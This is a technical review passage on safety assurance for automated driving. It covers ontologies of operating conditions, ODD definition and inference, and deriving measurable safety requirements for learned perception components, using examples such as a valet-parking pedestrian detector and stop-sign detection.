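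ISO 34503 supplies terms and requirements for a definition format. In April 2025, the standards body ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a machine-readable format with a data model and rules for including or excluding conditions. Engineers can store the result in spreadsheets, in the text format YAML or in a language for driving scenarios. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an engineer from Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles has presented the group's implementation of OpenODD at MOIA America. None of these formats is a description logic, so someone has to translate the file into a language such as OWL, the Web Ontology Language, to use a reasoner.

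ASAM has an OWL ontology called OpenXOntology. ASAM started the project because its road-traffic standards each defined the same central concepts separately, and it found that the definitions sometimes contradicted each other. OpenXOntology maps terms between standards without forcing them all into a single taxonomy. ASAM still lists its status as "concept", so anyone who builds on it should expect changes.

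Such mappings are also needed beyond ASAM's own standards. ISO counts motorcyclists as vulnerable road users, but the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) of Westhofen and colleagues limits the category to bicyclists and pedestrians. Heavy rain starts at 10 millimetres per hour in A.U.T.O. and at 7.7 in the valet parking study by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance. If a supplier tests a detector in rain of 8 millimetres per hour, the test covers heavy rain under the study's definition but not under A.U.T.O.'s.

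### Lean ontologies and upper ontologies

Engineers who need an ontology can usually start from an existing one. Luettin and colleagues found that many automotive ontologies cover only particular uses, but that engineers can reuse and extend them. In *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*, Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) recommend matching the level of detail to the task. They describe one ontology for generating training and test images that includes light sources, colours and pedestrians' clothing. Another, for deciding who has right of way at a junction, includes relations such as "has to yield". A pedestrian detector needs the detail of the image ontology, because clothing and light change what the camera records.

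Developers also choose whether to place the ontology under an upper ontology, a set of very general categories such as object and event. ISO/IEC 21838-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) describes the purpose as making separate domain ontologies work together, so that their users can exchange and combine data. The two hazard ontologies built on the Unified Foundational Ontology use an upper ontology in this way.

Westhofen and colleagues found no upper ontology that met their needs for automated reasoning, documentation, comprehensibility and modularity, so they instead imported small ontologies for subjects such as time, geometry, physics and perception. They call this a lean approach. Zipfl and colleagues use "lean" differently, for an ontology split into modules so that a car in traffic loads only those it needs and can reason quickly enough.

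For a single team with a fixed list of questions, the lean approach is easier to defend. The two hazard ontologies share an upper ontology but still disagree about whether a hazard is a situation or a disposition. However, the lean approach makes it harder to connect operating conditions to hazards later. A.U.T.O. describes a pedestrian as a separate individual in each moment of traffic and links these individuals with the relation "identical to", whereas the Hazard Ontology has situations that trigger events. To join the two, engineers would have to write the axioms by hand.

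### The six-layer model

A.U.T.O. takes its main structure from the six-layer model, an informal scheme for sorting everything in a traffic environment. Schuldt introduced the layer model, and Scholtes and colleagues adapted it to cities. The right-hand column below applies the model to a parking garage.

| Layer | Contents | In the garage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, bay markings, signs |
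| 2 | Roadside structures | Walls and pillars beside the lanes |
| 3 | Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Cones closing a bay for repairs |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Pedestrians, moving cars, parked cars |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Light, fog at the entrance |
| 6 | Digital information | A message that bay 14 is free |

In the six-layer model, parked cars belong to layer 4 because they can move. Layers 1 to 3 correspond roughly to what ISO calls scenery. ISO places wireless connectivity under environmental conditions, whereas the six-layer model has a separate layer for digital information.

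A pillar in layer 2 or a parked car in layer 4 can hide a pedestrian, so Westhofen and colleagues put occlusion in a separate perception module that all the layers can use. Each layer has a core with general concepts such as "lane" and one or more implementations with more specific versions of them. The whole ontology consists of 26 OWL files.

### How criticality phenomena justify a concept

Each concept in an ontology for a safety case needs a reason. An assessor may ask why the ontology distinguishes a bicycle from a personal mobility device. Westhofen and colleagues criticise earlier driving ontologies for reflecting only the views of their authors and sources. In their own ontology, they include a concept if it helps to describe a criticality phenomenon, meaning a factor or combination of factors associated with increased accident risk. They started from a catalogue of roughly 300 such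 phenomena in ordinary language and formalised 16 of them.

One example is a cyclist who rides over a pedestrian crossing and claims the right of way there. Under German traffic law, only a cyclist who has dismounted may claim it. The team wrote a rule that applies when the cyclist is on a lane not meant for driving, such as a pavement, at one moment and on the crossing at the next, while a driver approaches on an intersecting path. To state the rule, they added the concepts "bicyclist", "pedestrian crossing" and "non-driveable lane". They then defined each new concept by simpler ones until they reached basic concepts, such as "human", that they could not usefully define further. To find the phenomenon in recorded data, a program must read or compute every basic concept from the data.

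Some phenomena are too vague to define exactly. "Misconduct" covers more than anyone could list, so the team gave sufficient conditions for parts of it, such as driving at night without lights. For other phenomena, they gave only necessary conditions. For example, a vulnerable road user with access to the road must at least be near a driveable lane. A reasoner can use such a condition to rule the phenomenon out, but not to establish it. To detect the phenomenon in data, the team had to treat the condition as sufficient too, and they defined "near" as under 4 metres. In a parking garage, nearly every pedestrian is within 4 metres of a lane, so the phenomenon would apply almost all the time and would not help distinguish one situation from another. Reusing the ontology there would require new thresholds.

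Even a simple definition needs checking. A.U.T.O. defines a pedestrian as a human who does not drive a vehicle. This definition covers people in wheelchairs, whom the dictionary definition excluded, but read literally, it also covers car passengers.

The team designed the ontology to answer seven competency questions. The first four concern particular observations, and the last three concern the general statements. Below, CP is the class of things that show a phenomenon, and S is the class of scenarios that contain one.

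| | Question | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Does this scenario belong to the class? | S(s) | Does it contain an occluded pedestrian? |
| A2 | Does this individual show the phenomenon? | CP(i) | Is this pedestrian occluded? |
| A3 | Is this individual involved in it as an object? | ∃object⁻.⊤(i) | Is the ego vehicle causing the occlusion? |
| A4 | Does the observation fit the modelled knowledge? | O ⊨ Scenario(s) | Can a pedestrian move at 40 km/h? |
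| T1 | Do these classes exclude each other? | S₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Sₙ ⊑ ⊥ | Can a foggy night and sun glare coincide? |
| T2 | Is one class part of another? | S₁ ⊑ S₂ | Is every scenario with an occluded pedestrian one with an occluded road user? |
| T3 | Do the classes cover everything? | Scenario ⊑ S₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Sₙ | Do left turns and right turns cover all scenarios? |

The published evaluation by Westhofen and colleagues covers only A1 to A3. They left to future work the practical evaluation of T1 and T3, the questions used to find overlaps and gaps in a list of operating conditions.

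### The completeness argument

The team also argues that an ontology built this way can become complete with respect to safety. They assume that there are finitely many criticality phenomena and that each leaves recognisable traces in data. Analysts measure danger in recorded traffic, for example by the time left before a collision, and pick out the conflicts. If no known phenomenon explains a conflict, they identify the new phenomenon and add it to the list. Unexplained conflicts become rarer as the list grows, and the search should eventually end because the number of phenomena is finite. Westhofen and colleagues support both assumptions by drawing a comparison with human driving skill.

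A falling rate of unexplained conflicts is good evidence that the list covers the common phenomena, but weak evidence that it covers the rare ones. If a phenomenon contributes to one conflict in 10,000, analysts who study 10,000 independent conflicts have a 37% chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

A more serious problem for learned components is that the analysis is meant to find dangers that do not depend on how engineers build the system. Human drivers and neural networks make different mistakes. If reflections on a wet garage floor made a detector miss pedestrians but did not affect human drivers, recordings of human traffic would contain no conflicts caused by the reflections. An analysis that is complete in this sense therefore covers the traffic environment but not the detector's own weaknesses.

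### The test on drone recordings

Westhofen and colleagues used inD for their evaluation. This dataset of drone recordings from four intersections in Aachen, Germany, contains the paths of more than 11,500 road users. A drone can record drivers from above without influencing them, and it captures positions and dimensions accurately.

One recording closely resembles the valet hazard. A car approaches an intersection while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian from its driver. The pedestrian appears and the driver brakes hard. The reasoner identified the occlusion, the high relative speed, the car passing parked vehicles and the small distance that followed. It did not identify a strong braking manoeuvre because the car's deceleration stayed just under the threshold of 4.61 metres per second squared. A yes-or-no class does not record how close the deceleration came to the threshold. If engineers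 also store the measured value, an analyst can later find the event by lowering the threshold.

The larger test used 16 scenarios lasting about three minutes in total. Sampling them once per second gave 183 scenes, or snapshots, with 361 different traffic participants. The reasoner inferred 114,922 phenomena, about 628 per scene. The paper reports this as 1.74 phenomena per participant per scene, but that figure divides 628 by all 361 participants, although each scene contains only the few present at the time. Adding up the paper's breakdown by intersection gives a much higher range, from about 17 to 50.

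Between 76% and 95% of these inferences, depending on the intersection, concern hidden infrastructure such as lane markings. Without them, 2.5 to 4.2 phenomena per participant remain in each scene. The team itself questions whether the definitions are specific enough. If a hidden lane marking counts as a danger sign on every street, it doesn't help a test engineer choose which scenes to study.

They also checked whether occlusion correlates with crossing paths between cars and pedestrians. Only eight of the 1,386 car-pedestrian pairs had crossing paths, and seven of those involved occlusion. But occlusion occurred in 62% of all pairs, so chance alone would produce seven or more out of eight about one time in eight. The correlation was small, at 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

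The evaluation counts the reasoner's inferences but does not report how many were correct. It shows that the method runs on real traffic data, but not yet that the phenomena predict danger, which would take many more conflicts to show. The method also assumes that the recorded positions are perfectly accurate, which a car's own sensors could not guarantee.

### Why long recordings overload the reasoner

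A reasoner has to consider how individuals relate to one another, so its work grows much faster than the length of the recording. Westhofen and colleagues describe an urban scene with 80 dynamic objects and 200 parts of the road and roadside. At three scenes per second, 30 seconds of traffic contain 280 × 90 = 25,200 individuals. The paper gives more than 250,000, apparently a slip by a factor of ten, but even 25,200 individuals form about 635 million pairs and 16 trillion triples.

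Most of these pairs are irrelevant because nobody needs the distance between a lane in one scene and a car in another. The team therefore runs the reasoner on each scene separately, which reduces the number of pairs to about 7 million. Description logic is poorly suited to trigonometry, so ordinary code handles the geometry, such as checking whether a parked car blocks a line of sight. The code adds its results to the A-Box as facts, the reasoner infers what follows, and these steps repeat until the code has nothing new to add.

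For the remaining phenomena, which unfold over time, such as the cyclist moving from the pavement to the crossing, the program uses what the team calls temporal slicing. It first finds every concept connected, directly or through other axioms, to a temporal one. It then removes from the whole scenario all individuals that belong to none of these concepts, reasons over the much smaller remainder, and puts the removed individuals back. The test on 16 scenarios used only the scene-by-scene step, so it did not measure how well slicing copes with larger amounts of data. The reasoner, Pellet, also needed a lot of time and memory. As an alternative, the team suggests passing the sliced scenarios to a solver for a scenario language.

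### The attribute table of the valet parking study

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived operating conditions for the valet system from its hazards. They began with an ability graph, a diagram of what the system must be able to do and what each ability depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on the weather, the illumination and the angle of the sun. They then listed the events that lead up to a hazard and follow from it, traced their causes with a fault tree, and noted the conditions that affect each event. They gave each condition a unit and limits, aligned with a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

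| Condition | Unit | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lighting | lux | low: 0 to under 50; high: 50 to 150 |
| Environmental lighting | lux | overcast night: under 0.0001; starlight: to under 0.0011; twilight: to under 10.8; very dark day: to under 107.527; sunlight: above that |
| Rain | cm per hour | light: 0 to under 0.25; moderate: to under 0.77; heavy: 0.77 and more |
| Fog | visibility in metres | five classes, from severity 5 (under 60) to severity 1 (1,610 and more) |
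| Snow | visibility in km | heavy: under 0.5; moderate: to under 1; light: 1 and more |
| Speed of the car | km/h | low: 0 to under 31; medium: 31 to 60; high: 60 and more |

With this table, an engineer can replace "poor light" with a specific condition, such as environmental lighting under 10.8 lux. But a car at exactly 60 km/h is in both the medium and high speed classes, and vehicle lighting above 150 lux has no class.

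A reasoner could find both faults, but not from the published ontology. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance store a limit such as "≥ 0.77" as an individual of the class "constraint". To a reasoner this is only a name, with no numerical meaning. OWL can express numerical ranges, and the speed classes would then read:

- Speed_Medium ≡ ∃has_speed.[≥ 31, ≤ 60]
- Speed_High ≡ ∃has_speed.[≥ 60]
- ⊤ ⊑ ≤1 has_speed (nothing has more than one speed)

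The engineer now asks whether anything could belong to Speed_Medium ⊓ Speed_High, which is question T1. The reasoner reports that a car at 60 km/h could. The third axiom is essential because, without it, a car could have two speeds at once, such as 20 and 70 km/h, and the reasoner would also report an overlap between "low" and "high", though these ranges share no values.

Finding the gap takes a different axiom, which states that all vehicle lighting has some brightness:

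- Vehicle_Lighting ⊑ ∃has_lux.[≥ 0]

In question T3, the engineer asks whether Vehicle_Lighting ⊑ Lighting_Low ⊔ Lighting_High follows from the axioms. It does not, because a value of 200 lux satisfies the axioms and falls in neither class. Without the axiom that all lighting has a brightness value, it would not follow even if the table had no gaps, since the open-world assumption allows lighting with no brightness value.

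Engineers have to pose these statements as queries, not add them as axioms. If they declare that the two lighting classes cover everything, the reasoner infers that no vehicle lighting exceeds 150 lux. If another axiom allows only one brightness value, the reasoner reports a contradiction once somebody enters 200. This contradiction is useful in a test, but it comes late. The reasoner also cannot determine whether the table has a mistake or whether lighting above 150 lux is meant to lie outside the ODD. The engineers have to decide that and record it.

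Other faults lie in what the classes mean. The light-rain class starts at zero, so a dry day counts as light rain. If the air is perfectly clear, it also counts as light snow and fog of severity 1. A reasoner would detect the error only if someone had first defined "dry" as zero rain and declared that dry weather is not rain. A garage lit by lamps to 120 lux falls into the "sunlight" class. The speed classes are too coarse for the valet car, whose ODD caps its speed at about 10 km/h, so the car never leaves the lowest class. A pedestrian detector may well perform differently at 3 and at 10 km/h, but tests sorted by these classes could not show the difference.

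Separate limits also cannot describe conditions that depend on one another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only at 40 in rain. An ontology can include a rule linking two such conditions, but only if someone has identified the link.

### Operating conditions inferred from data

When experts do not know how conditions depend on one another, they can try to read this from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one axis per measured parameter. For the valet car, the axes might be brightness, rain and speed. Around each recorded point xᵢ they place a kernel, a function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the kernels into a single score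 for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out recordings and a chosen limit on how many acceptable conditions it may wrongly exclude. It gives isolated points narrower kernels than points with close neighbours, so a single odd recording adds little. If engineers supply examples that are definitely outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby kernels until those examples score low enough.

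A simpler method would draw the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, but the hull also encloses areas with no recorded data. Christensen and colleagues compared it with the kernel method on data for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, after removing a region from the recorded conditions. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points from the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it was given points from that region as counterexamples.

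They also compared the inferred conditions with a known ODD for a vertical and a horizontal version of the system. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the limit on wrong exclusions set at 10%, the method recognised only 59% of the points inside the known ODD for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% limit applies to new conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings had missed large parts of the ODD.

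The inferred region shows where data exist, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes safe ones that were not. If drivers often took a garage ramp too fast in dim light without incident, the method would include that combination. It would exclude a power cut that leaves the garage dark if none occurred during recording, even though the designers may need the car to handle it. An expert would probably think of the power cut but could overlook how a wet floor and low lamps together dazzle the camera. The researchers offer their method as a supplement to expert knowledge, and the two are most useful when compared. Engineers can test combinations that the experts' table permits but the recordings lack. If the recordings contain a combination that the table forbids, either the table or the operation of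 the car needs to change.

Both approaches require someone to choose what to describe. The kernel method needs a list of parameters before it can place any points, and that list is itself a vocabulary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list drivers and pedestrians as the traffic participants in the valet system. They have no entry for animals, which the detector in Esen and Liao's tests usually failed to recognise. A reasoner would not detect this omission unless another axiom mentioned animals, and recordings without a field for animals would not reveal it either.

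## Deriving safety requirements for a learned component

The valet system's top requirement is that the moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. To derive a requirement that developers can measure on a detector, engineers first have to work out which detector failures could lead to a collision, in which conditions those failures are likely, and how many of them the rest of the car can compensate for.

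### Attaching conditions to events

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance drew an ability graph for the valet system. Each edge from a higher ability to a lower one specifies the quality that the higher ability needs, such as a time limit or a sensing precision. The graph does not show how darkness leads to an injury.

The fault tree supplies those steps. It is a triple ⟨te, E, G⟩, where te is the top event, E is the set of all events, and G joins each event to its causes through an "and" or an "or". Analysts trace the hazard back to atomic events and attach operating conditions to them. The published algorithm needs correcting before it is implemented because, followed literally, it never records an atomic event two levels below the hazard, so that event gets no conditions.

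For the failure to detect an object, the study arrives at these links:

| Event | Conditions attached to it |
|---|---|
| Presence of the object | Open or closed car park; driver or pedestrian |
| Detection of the object | Rain, fog, snow; vehicle and environmental lighting; sun angle; speed of the car; curvature of the road |
| Brake execution | Wet, snow-covered or sandy surface; speed of the car |
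| Forward collision | Driver or pedestrian; speed of the car |

The table helps engineers assign each condition to the right component, but conditions can still get lost. It lists a wet surface only under braking, so an engineer working from it would not check whether reflections from a wet floor interfere with the camera. The omission of occlusion is more serious. The study names its hazard "danger of collision with pedestrians (hiding objects)", yet no event has a condition for how much of the pedestrian is hidden. A requirement derived from this table would cover fog but not a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

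Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits of the conditions by training decision trees on simulation traces. The resulting rules need checking. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts a car outside the ODD above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. At 60 km/h on a dry day, both rules apply. If engineers entered the rules as axioms and declared "inside" and "outside" to be disjoint, a reasoner would detect this conflict, but not that both thresholds are far above the valet car's limit of about 10 km/h.

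### How a detector can contribute to a hazard

"Detection of the object" can fail in several ways, and each needs its own requirement. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guide-word method HAZOP to perception. They look for a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings differs significantly from reality. Small differences don't count, because every such model lags a little behind the world and has limited precision. The driving software has nothing to check the model against, so a planner that works perfectly can still steer the car into someone the detector missed.

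Their simplest prompts, which they use for a whole vehicle, also work for the valet detector:

- **Omission:** the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path, and the car does not brake.
- **Commission:** it reports a pedestrian where there is none, and a car behind runs into the braking valet car.
- **Incorrect:** it finds the pedestrian but places her a metre to the side, outside the car's path.

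The safety requirements for a pedestrian detector limit its miss rate, false-alarm rate and position error. But a detector can satisfy all these limits and still contribute to an accident. If the requirement permits a position error of 50 centimetres, the detector could place a pedestrian who is in the vehicle's path 40 centimetres from her true position, just outside the path. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) include such outputs in their analysis in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They distinguish the required limit from the safety threshold because an output can meet the limit and still violate the threshold.

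Even an accurate output can be dangerous. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that roadworkers have replaced, and follows it into the next lane. In another, a collision-avoidance system trained by rewards banks an aircraft to the left, which was a good choice in many training situations, but the other aircraft is approaching head-on and banks to its right, as the rules of the air require both to do. Smith and colleagues class the first case as expected and the second as unexpected. They expect developers to prevent the first kind during development but to need safeguards in operation against the second.

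The usual component-level method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways a part can fail and traces the consequences. It would probably not list an accurate output as a failure, so Smith and colleagues want engineers to use both methods. In the garage, the detector might correctly find a person sitting in a parked car. If the emergency brake then stops the valet car abruptly, the fault lies in the requirement to brake for every person nearby, and more training images would not fix it.

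### The order of work in AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS, the assurance method from the University of York, puts the steps for deriving safety requirements in a fixed order. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The first two stages produce the requirements. AMLAS labels its documents with letters so that they can be cited in the safety argument.

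| Stage | Engineers start from | They produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements [A]; descriptions of the environment [B], the system [C] and the component [D] | Safety requirements allocated to the component [E]; scoping argument [G] |
| Requirements | [B], [C] and [E] | Machine-learning safety requirements [H]; results of validating them [J]; requirements argument [K] |

The requirements in [E] must not depend on any particular technology, so they would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector. In the second stage, engineers translate them into quantities that a machine-learning developer can measure. The translation must include at least a performance requirement and a requirement for robustness to variation in the surroundings. Experts then review the translation, or engineers simulate a system that meets the new requirements and check whether it stays safe.

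ISO/PAS 8800 follows a similar order but specifies different documents. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, applies it to a road-sign detector. The first phase produces a definition of the input space, a set of AI safety requirements and a list of known weaknesses. The input space is defined semantically by the operational design domain and syntactically by properties such as image size and resolution. Every refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure in the AI system. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

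Both accounts use stop-sign detection as their example. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass, how many frames of each it will record, and how far ahead it must see one to stop. The component must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres (SR1), and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position (SR3).

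The wording of the requirement on false detections (SR2) can change what it allows. Paterson and colleagues' version requires the probability of a false stop sign to be under 1% in each frame. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. He probably means the same, but a supplier could read his wording as permission to report false signs in up to 99% of frames.

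A single score then replaces all three requirements. The mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and the overlap between predicted and true boxes, must be at least 0.90 (MLR1). It must stay at or above that level across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign (MLR2). Replacing the requirements with this score is the weakest step in the example. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs with no false alarms and always misses the rest. Its average precision for stop signs is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

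Hawkins, and Paterson and colleagues, both recognise that the threshold needs justifying. They propose to show that a box overlap that violates the precision requirement (MLR1) also violates the distance requirement (SR3). This is the wrong way round, because MLR1 guarantees SR3 only if every output that violates SR3 also violates MLR1.

The reporting duty in ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to this example. In Hawkins's tests, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 in artificially altered images. If "high" fog in the list of conditions means more haze than that, the vehicle team has to know so it can restrict the ODD or add another sensor.

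### Detection range and missed frames

For the valet car, engineers can calculate the detection range from the stopping distance. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, it is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The following illustrative figures assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a cautious deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, well below the 7 that the valet car's brake must achieve. From 10 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres before it brakes and 1.3 metres while braking, about 2.7 metres in all. From 30 km/h, it needs about 15.7 metres to stop, nearly six times as much.

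If the detector may miss a pedestrian in a few frames, the detection range must increase. At ten frames per second, three missed frames delay detection by 0.3 seconds, which adds 0.8 metres at 10 km/h. The detector must therefore start searching for the pedestrian when she is about 3.5 metres away.

How often will it miss her three times in a row? Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent of one another, the answer is

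0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

Now suppose that in 1% of encounters, perhaps those with a half-hidden person in poor light, the detector misses 90% of the frames. The overall average can still be 5% if the rate in the other encounters is about 4.14%. Three misses in a row then have a probability of

0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.0414³ ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74%

This is about 59 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the difficult 1%. A test that measures only the average miss rate cannot distinguish the two detectors. SR1 has the same weakness, because the 5% of frames in which the component may fail could all show the same few signs.

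Requirements must therefore name the conditions in which they apply. If engineers demand a miss rate of at most 5% both for half-hidden people in poor light and for everyone else, the second detector does not meet the requirement. The limit of 0.0125% then holds in each named condition, provided that misses within the condition are independent. If one unusual coat makes the detector miss its wearer in every frame, the misses are not independent and the limit may not hold, so engineers have to limit the length of runs of misses directly.

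### From missed frames to crashes

A few misses in a row do not yet make a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two with a chain of probabilities. They describe a driving situation in which the car could cause a crash, and the pattern of detector errors that would make it do so. For each such pair,

P(crash) = P(crash | situation, pattern) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation)

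They then split the middle factor by conditions that affect what the detector perceives but not how the car moves, such as precipitation or a crowded street:

P(pattern | situation) = Σⱼ P(pattern | situation, conditionⱼ) × P(conditionⱼ | situation)

An ontology of operating conditions could supply these conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest finding them with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of ways that light, objects and cameras can disturb computer vision. Retraining the detector changes only the error rates within the conditions, so developers can update the bound without rebuilding the argument.

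In the case study, a car drives at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, which a trained lidar detector has to find at ten frames per second. The tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses. Calculation and simulation showed that a 0.48-second gap in braking could then cause a crash. This gap adds five frames to the nine, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

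| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% safety margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Crowded scenes account for about 89% of the combined bound because a sample of only 67 frames requires a wide margin. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in these scenes than elsewhere, so the developers should collect more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector in crowds.

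The final bound for this one hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which permits about one crash in 126 hours of driving at ten frames per second. The calculation counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash, which makes the figure pessimistic. But it also treats misses as independent, which is optimistic, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably go on missing it. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a separate formula for such cars. Until someone supplies that formula, the result is not a true upper bound.

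### The York lane-centring study

In a survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found that neither AMLAS nor its companion method for whole systems explains in detail how to write safety requirements for learned components or show where they came from. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) then tried to fill this gap in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. They traced one hazard, unintended departure from the lane, down to a trained lane detector in a car travelling on a motorway at a constant 31 metres per second.

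They began with an ordinary requirement, under which the detector must pass on the lane positions whenever the markings are visible. This sets no limit on errors. Their own template has slots for the context, a condition, a metric, a limit on it, the number of inputs over which it applies, a probability of failure and a confidence. An illustrative requirement for the valet detector would read:

*In a closed car park with lighting of at least 10.8 lux, when a pedestrian who is at least half visible is in the car's path and 3.5 metres away, the detector SHALL find her in at least one of the next three frames, with a failure probability of at most 0.0125% per encounter, at 95% confidence.*

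Testers can check this requirement, but demonstrating it by testing alone would take about 24,000 independent encounters without a failure.

The York chain has four levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability under 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways position error exceeds 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the system extrapolates old lane positions for at most 0.94 s |
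| Lane detector | Limits on false detections, missed markings and their persistence, including fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared position error under 0.66 m |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. For each link below the perception level, the team cites the paragraph that justifies it. This is the study's most useful contribution because it lets readers see which argument to challenge.

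The accuracy requirement is open to challenge. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that the model may fail in at most 2.7% of frames, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They then lowered the required accuracy to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They cited other safeguards in the system and offline validation results, but gave no calculation for the change.

The calculation behind the 2.7% also has a problem. It assumes that failures become more likely as a run continues, by a factor of 1.05, and that the probability of 143 failures in a row must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper does not print the formula, but multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the last, reproduces the published value. From about the 76th frame, however, these probabilities would exceed 1. For the 94-frame requirement, the paper allows detections to be absent in up to 79.8% of frames.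 This figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats frames as independent, so two requirements in the same chain seem to rest on opposite assumptions about whether failures cluster.

The position requirement also changes meaning between the perception level and the model level. The perception-level requirement limits the position error to 0.66 metres, but the model-level requirement applies the same number to the mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the perception-level limit.

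To cover the whole ODD, engineers divide it into partial operational domains. They write the requirements for a simple domain, such as a sunny motorway, then vary one attribute at a time and record which requirements apply. They continue until the union of the domains covers every condition that affects the model, and they mark the omitted attributes as irrelevant. In the garage, they could start with a fully visible pedestrian in good light, then add domains with dimmer light and partial occlusion. An ontology could represent these domains as classes, and a reasoner could check whether they leave a gap.

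The study covers only the writing of requirements. The team did not train or test a model against them, and left specifying the partial domains and the "confidence" slot to later work. They also set aside failures that a particular input triggers every time, because a probability is not useful for these. Developers must remove such failures, and must go back through the safety process if validation reveals any reproducible failure.

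### The semantic gap

The semantic gap between a concept and a camera image affects all these requirements, because they rely on words such as "pedestrian" and "half visible". Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe "pedestrian" as "an inherently unspecifiable concept".

People do not apply their own concepts consistently either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which participants labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 81% of them the same label. People in images are probably easier to label than web pages, so the figure does not apply to a pedestrian detector. But if labellers disagreed about even 5% of pedestrians, that would be as large as the miss rate in the calculation above.

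*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gets round the gap by taking human vision as the standard and leaving the concept undefined. If people still recognise a car in an image after frost has covered part of it, the network should too. The paper measures how much an image has changed with the visual change Δᵥ, which is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise, Δᵥ is 1 minus the image's score for visual information fidelity, an established measure of perceived quality.

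Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people, covering eight kinds of change, including blur, brightness and frost. They derived two requirements for frost from the results. The network's accuracy must not fall as long as Δᵥ is at most 0.84, and the share of images whose predicted label stays the same must not fall as long as Δᵥ is at most 0.91. Checking the first requirement takes correct labels for the images, while checking the second takes only the network's earlier predictions. They checked 13 trained image classifiers and reported weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

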